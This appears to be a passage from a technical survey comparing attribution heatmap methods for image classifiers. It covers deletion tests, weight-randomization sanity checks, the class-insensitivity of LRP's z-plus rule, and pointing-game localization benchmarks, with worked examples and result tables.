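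The single-deletion score was stable. Replacing the blank patch with random noise or a blurred copy gave rankings that correlated at 0.99 and 0.96 with the original ranking, whereas Blücher and colleagues found many different rankings. But a test with sixteen patches is too coarse to show where the evidence lies within a patch, and on finer grids most methods score close to zero. Deleting a single patch also misses evidence that has a substitute elsewhere in the image, such as a second dog.

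A method scores well on this test if its heatmap agrees with the one that occlusion analysis would give using the same patches. This helps explain why the highest score in the study, 0.797, was for BagNet-33, a network that classifies images by adding up evidence from small patches. Removing a patch takes away little more than that patch's own contribution, so a heatmap of contributions should closely match the effects of the deletions.

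### Averaging gradients and relevances

In ROAR, averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image made the heatmap worse with ordinary SmoothGrad, but better when the gradients were squared before averaging. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy on Birdsnap was 56.08% for the plain gradient, 65.02% for SmoothGrad and 12.40% for the squared version. Lower accuracy means that the removed pixels held more of the evidence.

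Squaring the gradients before averaging them stops positive and negative values from cancelling. Suppose one pixel has gradients of 3, −3, 2 and −2 in four noisy copies of an image, and another has a gradient of 1 in all four. Ordinary SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1, Squared SmoothGrad gives them 6.5 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 6.5 and 0. Ordinary averaging hides the first pixel's strong but variable influence. VarGrad gives zero to any pixel with a constant gradient, so its heatmap for a linear classifier would be blank, because every gradient in a linear classifier is constant.

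Blücher and colleagues found that averaging raised the SRG of sensitivity analysis from 0.25 to 0.30 but lowered that of integrated gradients from 0.23 to 0.12. A likely reason is that the signed scores of integrated gradients can cancel out when averaged, while sensitivity analysis uses only the size of each gradient. Hesse and colleagues found that averaging improved integrated gradients in ordinary deletion but harmed it in single deletion. In tests by Rong and colleagues, changing the infill alone moved averaged integrated gradients from last to first among four versions of the method. Averaging also tends to smooth a heatmap, and smoother heatmaps do better in some of these tests whether or not they are more faithful.

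None of these experiments averaged LRP heatmaps over noisy copies of the input, so they don't show whether averaging would improve LRP. LRP may need averaging less because the gamma rule already has some smoothing built in. In the two-pixel network at (1, 4), the contributions to neuron h₁ add up to 1. With γ = 1, the rule's denominator is 4, so the rule multiplies the backward signal by 1/4. If x₁ falls to 0.7, the multiplier drops to about 0.05, and it reaches zero just as the neuron switches off. The gradient's multiplier stays at 1 until the neuron switches off, then jumps to 0. The gamma rule therefore removes one source of the speckle that SmoothGrad averages away.

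## Tests that randomize the network's weights

A randomization test replaces the classifier's learned weights with random numbers and checks whether the heatmap changes. The image stays the same, unlike in a deletion test. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if an attribution method gives the same heatmap for it as for the trained network, the heatmap can't show what the trained network learned or help an engineer find its faults. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test and applied it to gradient-based methods.

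### Randomizing layers from the output downwards

The main version of the test works through the network from the top:

1. Compute a heatmap with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random values and compute the heatmap again.
3. Measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.
4. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left.

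Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps for Inception v3 on ImageNet, and for small networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They measured similarity in several ways, including rank correlation with and without the signs of the scores. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares matching patches of the two heatmaps and equals 1 if the heatmaps are identical, and HOG similarity, which compares the directions of edges.

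The heatmaps of the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps did not change, however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those heatmaps by Grad-CAM's, failed for the same reason. A software bug caused part of this result. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that the code had kept both methods' heatmaps identical when the early layers changed. In their own tests, guided backpropagation still gave the same heatmap after they randomized the last layer.

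Results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on whether the heatmap values kept their signs. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, and the rank correlation without signs stayed high. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The two-pixel network shows how the two correlations can differ. Its output is the sum of h₁ and h₂, each with a weight of 1. Replacing those weights with random values of −1 and 0.5 changes gradient times input from (3, 6) to (−3, 6). Without signs, the heatmap is unchanged, although x₁ now counts against the class.

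The outline remains visible in the heatmaps after the weights are randomized because these methods multiply by the image. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers and found that the image's structure dominated the product, especially when much of the image was zero. They did not test LRP, but its basic rule inherits this property from gradient times input.

Even without the multiplication, an untrained network can produce outlines. In a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which surrounding neurons are active, and that pattern changes at edges. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, notes that SmoothGrad passes the test, but its heatmap becomes a noisy edge drawing instead of pure noise.

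Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them. Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps from these networks differed from those of properly trained ones. Gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the shape of the digit clearly, and an analyst could have mistaken their heatmaps for genuine explanations.

### Why the starting class hardly affects a z-plus heatmap

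Sixt and colleagues extended the test to LRP and found that most of its versions failed. They explain the failure with linear algebra. The z-plus rule passes relevance down one layer by multiplying it by a matrix of shares:

R(lower layer) = Z · R(upper layer), with Zᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺

No share is negative, and each column of Z adds up to 1. The heatmap is the product of all these matrices, applied to the relevance at the output:

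R(pixels) = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · R(output)

The matrices depend on the image and the weights, but not on the class. The choice of class affects only the starting point, R(output).

Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]. Each neuron then sends 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. The explanation of one class starts with (1, 0) and that of the other with (0, 1). Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular.

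| Layers passed | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two explanations to a fifth of its previous size. After many layers, the product of the matrices approaches a matrix in which every entry is 0.5. This matrix has rank one, meaning its columns are all multiples of a single column c, so multiplying it by any starting vector gives a multiple of c. Software rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which removes differences in scale, so the class can change only the heatmap's overall sign.

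Sixt and colleagues prove that the columns of a product of non-negative matrices approach a single direction as more matrices are multiplied, provided the sequence of matrices converges to a limit with no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. Each new column of the product is a non-negative combination of the old ones, so it lies inside the cone they span. Repeated multiplication narrows this cone to a line.

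The excluded cases matter for real networks. If every neuron passes all its relevance to the one directly below it, the matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 1]], its columns are perpendicular, and relevance from the two starting points never mixes. A convolution with 1 × 1 filters connects only neurons at the same position, so relevance converges separately at each position. Overlapping 3 × 3 filters mix relevance across positions, but more slowly than a fully connected layer does.

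The theorem describes an infinitely long product of matrices, but VGG-16 has only 16 weight layers. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. Products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the remaining differences were too small for the computer's arithmetic to represent.

Negative shares can prevent convergence. With the matrix [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]], the columns still add up to 1, so relevance is conserved. But after three layers, the two starting points have become (4.5, −3.5) and (−3.5, 4.5), further apart than at the beginning. The basic LRP rule can produce negative shares. DeepLIFT avoids convergence because its positive and negative relevance feed into each other. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two, DeepLIFT converged as well.

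### Measurements on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

The alpha-beta rule with β above zero also has negative shares, but the theorem doesn't show whether they are large enough to matter. Sixt and colleagues measured this on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They left the trained weights intact, started the backward pass from random numbers instead of a class score, and compared results from different random starts layer by layer. With the converging rules, the cosine similarity between these results reached at least 0.99.

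| LRP version | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic rule, without a stabilizer | No convergence |
| Z-plus rule | Fast convergence |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Convergence |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Considerable convergence on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16, with noisy heatmaps |
| Basic rule in fully connected layers, alpha-beta in convolutional layers | Convergence only within the convolutional layers |

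DeepLIFT was the only other exception among the methods with modified backward rules. The problem also occurs in shallow networks. In a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the median similarity for the z-plus rule was above 0.999999.

Two further experiments gave the same grouping. In the first, Sixt and colleagues computed one heatmap for the correct class and another for a random class. The SSIM between the two was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. For one photograph, the z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", scaled to run from 0 to 1, differed by a total of 0.000371 (L1 norm). In the second experiment, they randomized the weights from the top down. SSIM stayed close to 1 for the converging methods even after some of the convolutional layers were random.

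The composite in the last row of the table did better on VGG-16. Its heatmaps changed with the weights, but mostly in how strongly they coloured each part of the image. The fully connected layers could move relevance from one region to another, while the convolutional layers still determined the detail within each region. On ResNet-50 the composite did not solve the problem. That network's pooling layer gives every position the same relevance vector, and the last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 filters mix nearly the whole image. Contrastive LRP, which subtracts a heatmap for the other classes, did not remove the convergence either.

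Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers had overlooked the problem because most test photographs show one kind of object, so nobody needed to tell two classes apart. They also accept that the problem may be harmless in some uses. A classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, for example, may rely on local features that don't compete with evidence for another class.

### What top-down randomization leaves intact

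The main defence of LRP is *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). Five of its six authors had also run the 2015 comparison. The paper first shows that two kinds of test give contradictory results. In one, the researchers blurred the 30 regions each method ranked highest, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the class probability much more than blurring those chosen by the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Yet guided backpropagation and LRP did worse in the randomization test.

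Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful heatmap should often stay similar after randomization, because much of the network is left intact. They write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ stands for the still-trained lower layers and g for the randomized layers above them. If φ does not respond to a pixel, f cannot respond to it either, whatever the weights in g, so a faithful heatmap must give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization. When they randomized VGG-16 above layer 12, LRP heatmaps still marked a face, a hat and the outline of a fish, and left a lake and some grass blank, as before.

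Skip connections preserve even more. In a residual network such as ResNet-34, these connections copy values past a group of layers and add them back in afterwards. To a first approximation, the output is then

f(x) = A(x, random weights) + B(x)

where B does not depend on the randomized layer. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34 and found that the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated with their original values. The heatmap barely changed, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection. A method whose heatmap changed completely would have misrepresented a network that had changed only a little.

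Strongly active neurons also tend to stay important. In the two-pixel network, h₁ has the value 1 and h₂ has the value 8. If the output weights are random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, h₂ still makes the larger contribution, in absolute terms, in about 92% of draws. Binder and colleagues prove a general version for a single neuron with two groups of inputs, in which every value in the large group is at least K times every value in the small group. When the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's total exceeds it is at most

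P = 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(n_small / n_large))

where n_small and n_large are the numbers of inputs in each group. With one input in each group and K = 10, P is about 3%. With a hundred small inputs for each large one, it rises to 25%. The proof covers one neuron, and Binder and colleagues rely on experiments to extend it to whole networks.

These arguments are strong against treating every similarity as a failure, but much weaker against the class comparison by Sixt and colleagues, who kept all the trained weights and changed only the class. Strongly active neurons could make the heatmaps for two classes somewhat alike, but the same would be true of basic LRP, which also multiplies by the neurons' values. Yet basic LRP gave clearly different heatmaps for different classes, while the z-plus rule gave nearly identical ones.

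The contradiction between the tests also has a simpler explanation. If a photograph shows one main object, a heatmap method that marks this object for every class will do well in a deletion test for the predicted class, because it finds the right region. It will still do badly when its heatmaps for different classes are compared, because they all mark the same region.

### How similarity scores reward noise

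Binder and colleagues also object to how the test measures similarity. For matching patches A and B of two heatmaps, the version of SSIM they analyse is

SSIM = [(2·μ_A·μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2·σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean of a patch, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. For fixed means and variances and a non-negative covariance, SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. A low SSIM counts as a pass, so a heatmap of pure noise scores very well.

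Suppose a method always draws the same pattern, with variance 1, and adds unrelated noise, also with variance 1, for each network. The pattern does not depend on the weights, so the method ought to fail the test. But the heatmaps for two networks have a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2 each, so with equal means and negligible constants the SSIM is 2/4 = 0.5. If the noise has a variance of 9, the SSIM falls to 2/20 = 0.1 and the method seems highly sensitive to the weights. Binder and colleagues show that rank correlation and mean squared error have the same weakness.

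Gradients in deep networks vary almost like noise, so gradient-based methods may score well on the test because their heatmaps are speckled. Repeating the calculation with the same network and image gives the same speckle, so if the speckle changes after randomization, it does depend on the weights. But the low SSIM does not show whether the speckle contains useful information about the network.

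Cosine similarity can mislead in the other direction. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports the test for a vision transformer with a built-in heatmap. After full randomization, the new heatmap shared only 10.9% of its top-ranked tenth of patches with the original, close to the 10% expected by chance. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. Smooth heatmaps without negative values nearly always have a high cosine similarity. For instance, (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a similarity of 0.987 although they rank the three regions in opposite orders.

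The worked example of the z-plus rule also has this defect, because after three layers (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504) still rank the neurons differently. In a photograph, the common pattern usually has strong peaks, so such tiny differences would rarely change the ranking. The high SSIM values in the class comparison also support this reading.

### Heatmaps that drift towards the input image

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a different explanation for why heatmaps can stay similar when a network's weights are randomized. The z-plus rule and guided backpropagation both filter out negative terms during the backward pass. Zheng and colleagues prove that, in a network with one large hidden layer of random weights, this filtering makes the heatmap approximate the input image.

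A ReLU neuron is active only if its weights point to the same side as the image. If an image points in the direction (1, 0) and three active neurons have the weights (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), the weights add up to (2.4, 0), which points the same way as the image. Random weights still cover all directions, so this also happens after a layer is randomized. An ordinary gradient subtracts some of the weights. If it subtracts the second neuron's, the sum is (1, −1.4), which points in a different direction from the image.

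Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by deleting weights instead of randomizing them. They kept only 0.25% of the input neurons in a fully connected layer, and one row and one column of each convolutional filter. The heatmaps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which they read as predicting that no change to the top layers should change the heatmaps. That reading is too broad, because deleting most of the weights tends to create empty or perpendicular columns, the cases that the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes.

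Their experiment on strongly active neurons is better evidence against Binder and colleagues. They started the backward pass from only the most active 10% of neurons in a layer, and then from only the least active 10% of the neurons that were active. In the upper layers, both gave almost the same heatmap, so large activations cannot be the only reason heatmaps persist.

Heatmaps from trained networks also resembled the input less closely than those from random networks. They lost background details such as leaves and branches but kept the edges of a bird. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps show which parts of the image the network has kept and used, not how much each part contributed to a class. Even though the class hardly affected such a heatmap, it would contain information about the trained network.

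### Repairs to the test

The easiest way to fix the test is to keep the signs of the scores. Sundararajan and Taly showed in a 2018 reply, cited by Binder and colleagues, that integrated gradients passes the test if the comparison uses signed heatmaps. Other critics found that the same method could pass or fail depending on the classification task, which is a reason to run the test on several tasks.

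Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization affects a heatmap at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They suggest leaving out both pixels to which the lower layers do not respond and relevance that passes through skip connections. They admit that these corrections are hard to define in general and would have to vary with the network's design. They also suggest randomizing from the bottom up, which would remove the strongly active features that top-down randomization preserves. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of metrics for explanations, lists both orders among the common versions of the test, along with randomizing single layers or the whole network at once.

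A more radical proposal is to compare the backward calculations instead of the heatmaps. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the random paths that its two games trace through the network. If two networks take each path with probabilities P and Q, the Hellinger distance between them is

H = √(1 − Σ √(P · Q)), summed over all paths

The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks share no path. If randomization changed the z-plus path probabilities in the two-pixel network from 1/9 and 8/9 to 1/2 and 1/2, the distance would be 0.31.

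The distance rose as soon as the top layer was randomized, then levelled off near its value for a completely random network. The heatmaps changed less. On a vision transformer, the alpha-beta rule's heatmap still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original after full randomization, the highest of all the methods. On VGG-16, the correlation for the epsilon rule's heatmap was 0.341. The calculation therefore depended on the weights, but adding up the paths into one score per pixel removed much of that dependence.

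This helps locate the problem but doesn't solve it, because people who use heatmaps see only the scores. *Playing the Network Backward* concedes that the heatmaps still fail. The distance can also be too sensitive to be useful. On VGG-16, the version for the alpha-beta rule reached its maximum of 1 even between two photographs of the same class.

### What a failed test shows about faithfulness

Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and print the noise as a heatmap. It would pass because any change to the weights would completely change the heatmap, even though the heatmap would explain nothing. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient, and Adebayo and colleagues did not intend their results as a verdict on existing methods.

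Failing this test is more informative than passing it, but only if randomizing the weights changed the network's output. If a skip connection kept the class scores nearly the same, a stable heatmap is correct. Comparing the heatmaps for two classes avoids this problem, because the network is left intact and the two scores differ. If z-plus produces the same heatmap for both classes, that heatmap cannot explain why the network scored one class higher than the other. It can still do well in a deletion test, because it may mark regions that activate many of the network's features, and destroying those regions would lower the score.

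How much these tests weaken the 2015 comparison depends on the LRP rule. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 produced the sharp heatmaps with the smallest file sizes, but Sixt and colleagues later found that this setting converges. Its sharpness is therefore poor evidence of a better explanation. The epsilon rule, which had the highest AOPC, keeps negative shares, so the rank-one theorem does not apply to it. These studies did not include the class comparison with ε = 1 or ε = 100, the values that performed best in 2015.

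The gamma rule falls between the two. At neuron h₁ of the two-pixel network, x₂ gets a share of −0.5 when γ = 1 and −0.06 when γ = 10. Larger values of γ probably make heatmaps both smoother and less dependent on the class, so anyone who uses a composite with the gamma rule should compute heatmaps for at least two classes and check that they differ.

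## Tests of whether heatmaps point to the named object

If a photograph shows a zebra next to an elephant, a heatmap for "zebra" should highlight the zebra. A heatmap can change with the class and still highlight the wrong animal. Localization tests check for this by comparing heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Unlike deletion tests, they don't alter the photograph, so they avoid unnatural images. But they assume that the classifier recognises an object by the object itself and not by its surroundings, which deletion tests don't need to assume.

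### The pointing game and attribution localization

The pointing game counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel of a heatmap lies on the named object, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the share of hits. Attribution localization (AL) uses the whole heatmap and computes the share of relevance that falls on the object:

AL = (Σ |Rᵢ| over the object's pixels) / (Σ |Rᵢ| over all pixels)

The test in *Playing the Network Backward* ignores whether a heatmap's values are positive or negative, so evidence against the class also counts in the heatmap's favour if it falls on the object. Some researchers mark the object with a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around it, and others with a mask that follows its outline. Boxes are more lenient because they can include a lot of background, as does the box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015).

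AL partly measures how concentrated a heatmap is. Suppose an image has four equal regions with scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the object fills the first. The heatmap scores a hit in the pointing game, and its AL is 4/8 = 0.5. Squaring every score gives 16, 4, 1 and 1, which raises AL to 16/22 = 0.73. The ranking of the regions hasn't changed, so a deletion test would give both heatmaps the same result.

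A heatmap with the same score everywhere has an AL equal to the share of the image that the object covers, which is also the probability that a randomly chosen pixel scores a hit. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a better baseline for the pointing game is to point at the centre of every image. This baseline scores 69.5% on the test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 categories of everyday objects, and 27.7% on COCO, which has 80 categories and more crowded scenes.

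### Excitation backpropagation, 2016

Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). They counted a hit if the heatmap's highest-valued pixel fell within 15 pixels of the object. They used 4,952 images from VOC and 40,137 from COCO, and told each method which category to look for so that the network's own classification errors didn't affect the results. A "difficult" subset contained only images in which the object covered less than a quarter of the picture and another category was present.

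The table gives accuracy in per cent for GoogLeNet.

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

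Sensitivity analysis beat LRP in every column, the reverse of the 2015 result. On CNN-S, a shallower network, sensitivity analysis scored 78.6% on VOC, while LRP scored 68.1%, slightly worse than pointing at the centre.

This is weaker evidence against LRP than it looks, because excitation backpropagation is itself a form of LRP. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* notes that excitation backpropagation equals the z-plus rule applied in every layer. For this method, Zhang and colleagues used separate images to choose an intermediate layer, stopped the backward pass there, and enlarged the coarse map. For the method labelled "LRP", they ran the LRP developers' software down to the pixels. So one version of LRP, stopped at a well-chosen layer, roughly matched the gradient, and another version fell well behind it.

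The software was also slow. It could take 30 seconds per heatmap on VGG-16, so that network has no LRP result.

The ranking also depended on the task. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues drew the tightest box around the high-scoring pixels of each ImageNet heatmap. They counted an error if the overlap between this box and the correct one was less than half of the area the two boxes covered together. The error rate was 38.7% for excitation backpropagation, 41.6% for sensitivity analysis and 57.8% for LRP. The contrastive version, which had scored highest in the pointing game, had an error rate of 57.0% because it usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object.

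A third test used heatmaps to find the image region that matches a phrase in a caption. LRP did slightly better than sensitivity analysis, ranking a correct region in its top five in 51.6% of cases compared with 49.6%. Its lead was larger for small regions, at 36.8% compared with 32.9%.

### Contrastive relevance propagation, 2018

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, made LRP heatmaps for the three classes a network ranked most likely and for a random group of other classes. On AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the heatmaps for one photograph were almost identical. For a picture of a zebra and an elephant, LRP highlighted both animals whichever class the heatmap was for.

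Gu and colleagues' finding that LRP heatmaps do not clearly differ between classes holds for the version of LRP they used, but not for LRP in general. They applied the z-plus rule in every layer except the first, and that rule loses class information over many layers. They attributed the similarity to the pattern of active neurons and winning positions in the pooling layers, which is the same whichever class is being explained. But basic LRP uses the same pattern, and Sixt and colleagues later found that its heatmaps clearly differ between classes.

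Their remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a second heatmap that represents everything except the target class:

R(contrastive) = max(0, R − R(dual))

One way to compute the dual heatmap is to share the target's score equally among all the other classes and propagate it back from them. The other, which follows Zhang and colleagues, is to reverse the sign of the target's weights in the last layer.

We can illustrate the first version by adding a second class to the two-pixel network, with the score g = 2·h₁ + 0.5·h₂. For the image (1, 4), g = 2 + 4 = 6.

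1. The z-plus heatmaps are (1, 8) for f and (2, 4) for g. Both rank x₂ first.
2. To contrast f with g, start from g's output neuron with f's score of 9. The dual heatmap is (3, 6).
3. The difference is (1, 8) − (3, 6) = (−2, 2), and removing the negative value leaves (0, 2).
4. The same steps for g give (2, 4) − (0.67, 5.33) = (1.33, −1.33), which leaves (1.33, 0).

The contrastive heatmaps highlight x₂ for f and x₁ for g, but they no longer divide up the class score. The two heatmaps being subtracted have the same total, so their difference sums to zero before the negative values are removed. A contrastive heatmap shows what favours one class over the others and leaves out evidence the classes share. Sensitivity analysis can't use the version with reversed weights, because reversing the weights doesn't change the size of the gradient, so the subtraction gives a blank map.

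Gu and colleagues tested their method, contrastive LRP, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Pointing at the centre of the image does surprisingly well on this dataset, so they made the pointing game harder. They kept the highest-scoring pixels that together held a given share of the heatmap's total, and counted a hit only if all of them lay inside the object's bounding box. Contrastive LRP did much better than ordinary LRP at every share they tried.

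They also ran a very short deletion test, replacing one 9 × 9 patch at the heatmap's highest point with average pixel values. The table shows how far the correct class's score fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
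| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Sensitivity analysis did slightly better than ordinary LRP on both networks, but the test checks only a heatmap's peak, whereas the 2015 comparison removed a hundred regions. Guided backpropagation did best on VGG-16, although its heatmaps hardly change when the top layer's weights are randomized.

### Composite rules and relevance inside the box

LRP's developers had been choosing rules to suit each network for some time. In 2017, Montavon and colleagues recommended α = 2 and β = 1 for CaffeNet, the 2012 architecture, but found α = 1 and β = 0 more stable for the deeper GoogLeNet. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) compared composites of rules by the share of relevance that fell inside bounding boxes. Samek and Binder, two of LRP's inventors, co-wrote the paper.

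The composite relevance method uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) says this is meant to combine the two rules' strengths and limit their weaknesses. A variant adds a "flat" rule in the lowest layers, which smooths the heatmap by spreading relevance evenly over a neuron's inputs.

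*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) lists several composites from the literature:

| Composite | First convolutional layer | Other convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-plus | z-plus | z-plus | epsilon |
| Alpha-2-beta-1 | α = 2, β = 1 | α = 2, β = 1 | epsilon |
| Custom, for Relation Networks | box rule | z-plus | z-plus |

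A Relation Network is a model that answers questions about images. The box rule, which is unrelated to bounding boxes, takes into account the lowest and highest values a pixel can have.

Box share is a reasonable way to choose among LRP versions if the classifier relies mainly on objects. But if researchers choose a composite because it puts relevance inside boxes, it's unsurprising if that composite later beats the gradient on a localization test. The 2022 search also used PASCAL VOC 2012 because its pictures are more varied and lack ImageNet's bias towards the centre. A composite that just favours the middle of the picture would gain less on these pictures.

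### The 2026 benchmark on ImageNet-S masks

The most detailed comparison is in *Playing the Network Backward*, which covers ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It uses 565 test photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object masks. The paper proposes the Routing Game, a new adaptation of the alpha-beta rule, and comes from the Berlin institutions where much of the work on LRP was done.

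The table gives the results for ResNet-50. The pooled column shows the pointing game results after averaging each heatmap over squares of 16 × 16 pixels. The deletion column shows the average class score as the top fifth of the pixels are replaced with the image's mean colour, so lower is better.

| Method | AL | Pointing game | Pointing game, pooled | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.481 | 0.556 | 0.630 | 5.91 |
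| Integrated gradients | 0.510 | 0.635 | 0.743 | 5.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.549 | 0.789 | 0.919 | 5.17 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.603 | 0.775 | 0.880 | 5.14 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.664 | 0.873 | 0.959 | 6.15 |
| LRP, gamma composite | 0.711 | 0.842 | 0.958 | 4.53 |
| Routing Game | 0.719 | 0.763 | 0.912 | 4.70 |

The gamma composite beats sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad in every column. Its 95% interval in AL is 0.695 to 0.726, far above SmoothGrad's 0.530 to 0.569. The epsilon rule is much closer to SmoothGrad, which beats it in both versions of the pointing game and has practically the same deletion score. Grad-CAM, which is also gradient-based, locates objects well but has the worst deletion score in the table.

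Pooling makes a large difference because the ordinary pointing game depends on a single pixel, so one stray bright pixel in a speckled map can turn a hit into a miss. Maps made of large uniform patches have an advantage, because many pixels can tie for the highest value and the software records a hit if any of them touches the object. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by hiding groups of neighbouring pixels, scores 0.965 on ResNet-50, with about a thousand pixels tied. Choosing one of the tied pixels at random lowers the score to 0.825, just below that of the gamma composite.

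On the other two networks the rankings are less consistent.

| Method | VGG-16, AL | VGG-16, deletion | ViT-B/16, AL | ViT-B/16, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.522 | 10.96 | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 11.89 | 0.458 | 7.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 9.24 | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.613 | 8.61 | 0.592 | 6.88 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.601 | 10.07 | 0.644 | 6.64 |

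Both LRP rules have better AL scores than the three gradient-based methods on both networks. On VGG-16, though, the gamma rule has a worse deletion score than SmoothGrad and a lower pointing-game score than sensitivity analysis (0.692 against 0.738). With pooling, the gamma rule scores 0.908 in the pointing game, above sensitivity analysis at 0.812 but below SmoothGrad at 0.915.

The 2016 and 2026 tests gave opposite results for sensitivity analysis and LRP, and several differences between the tests could explain this. Zhang and colleagues blurred the gradient maps slightly, which has an effect similar to pooling, and used older LRP settings. They also tested scenes with several categories, where a method scores lower if it ignores the class. On ImageNet photographs with one main object, a method can highlight that object for every class without lowering its score.

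*Playing the Network Backward* provides a partial check by also testing ViT-B/16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, with a separate mask for each category in a photograph. The gamma rule still scores higher than SmoothGrad in AL (0.403 against 0.344), but its lead is about half as large as on ImageNet-S. Objects that cover less of the picture could also narrow the gap, so the smaller lead can't be attributed to class confusion alone.

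### Unequal tuning

The benchmark chose each method's settings on 50 separate photographs, one per class, and then measured the results on the test set. It made this choice twice, once for localization and once for deletion. The tables above use the settings chosen for localization. The number of settings varied widely between methods:

| Method | Settings tried on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 1 |
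| SmoothGrad | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 7 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 30 |
| Routing Game | 544 |

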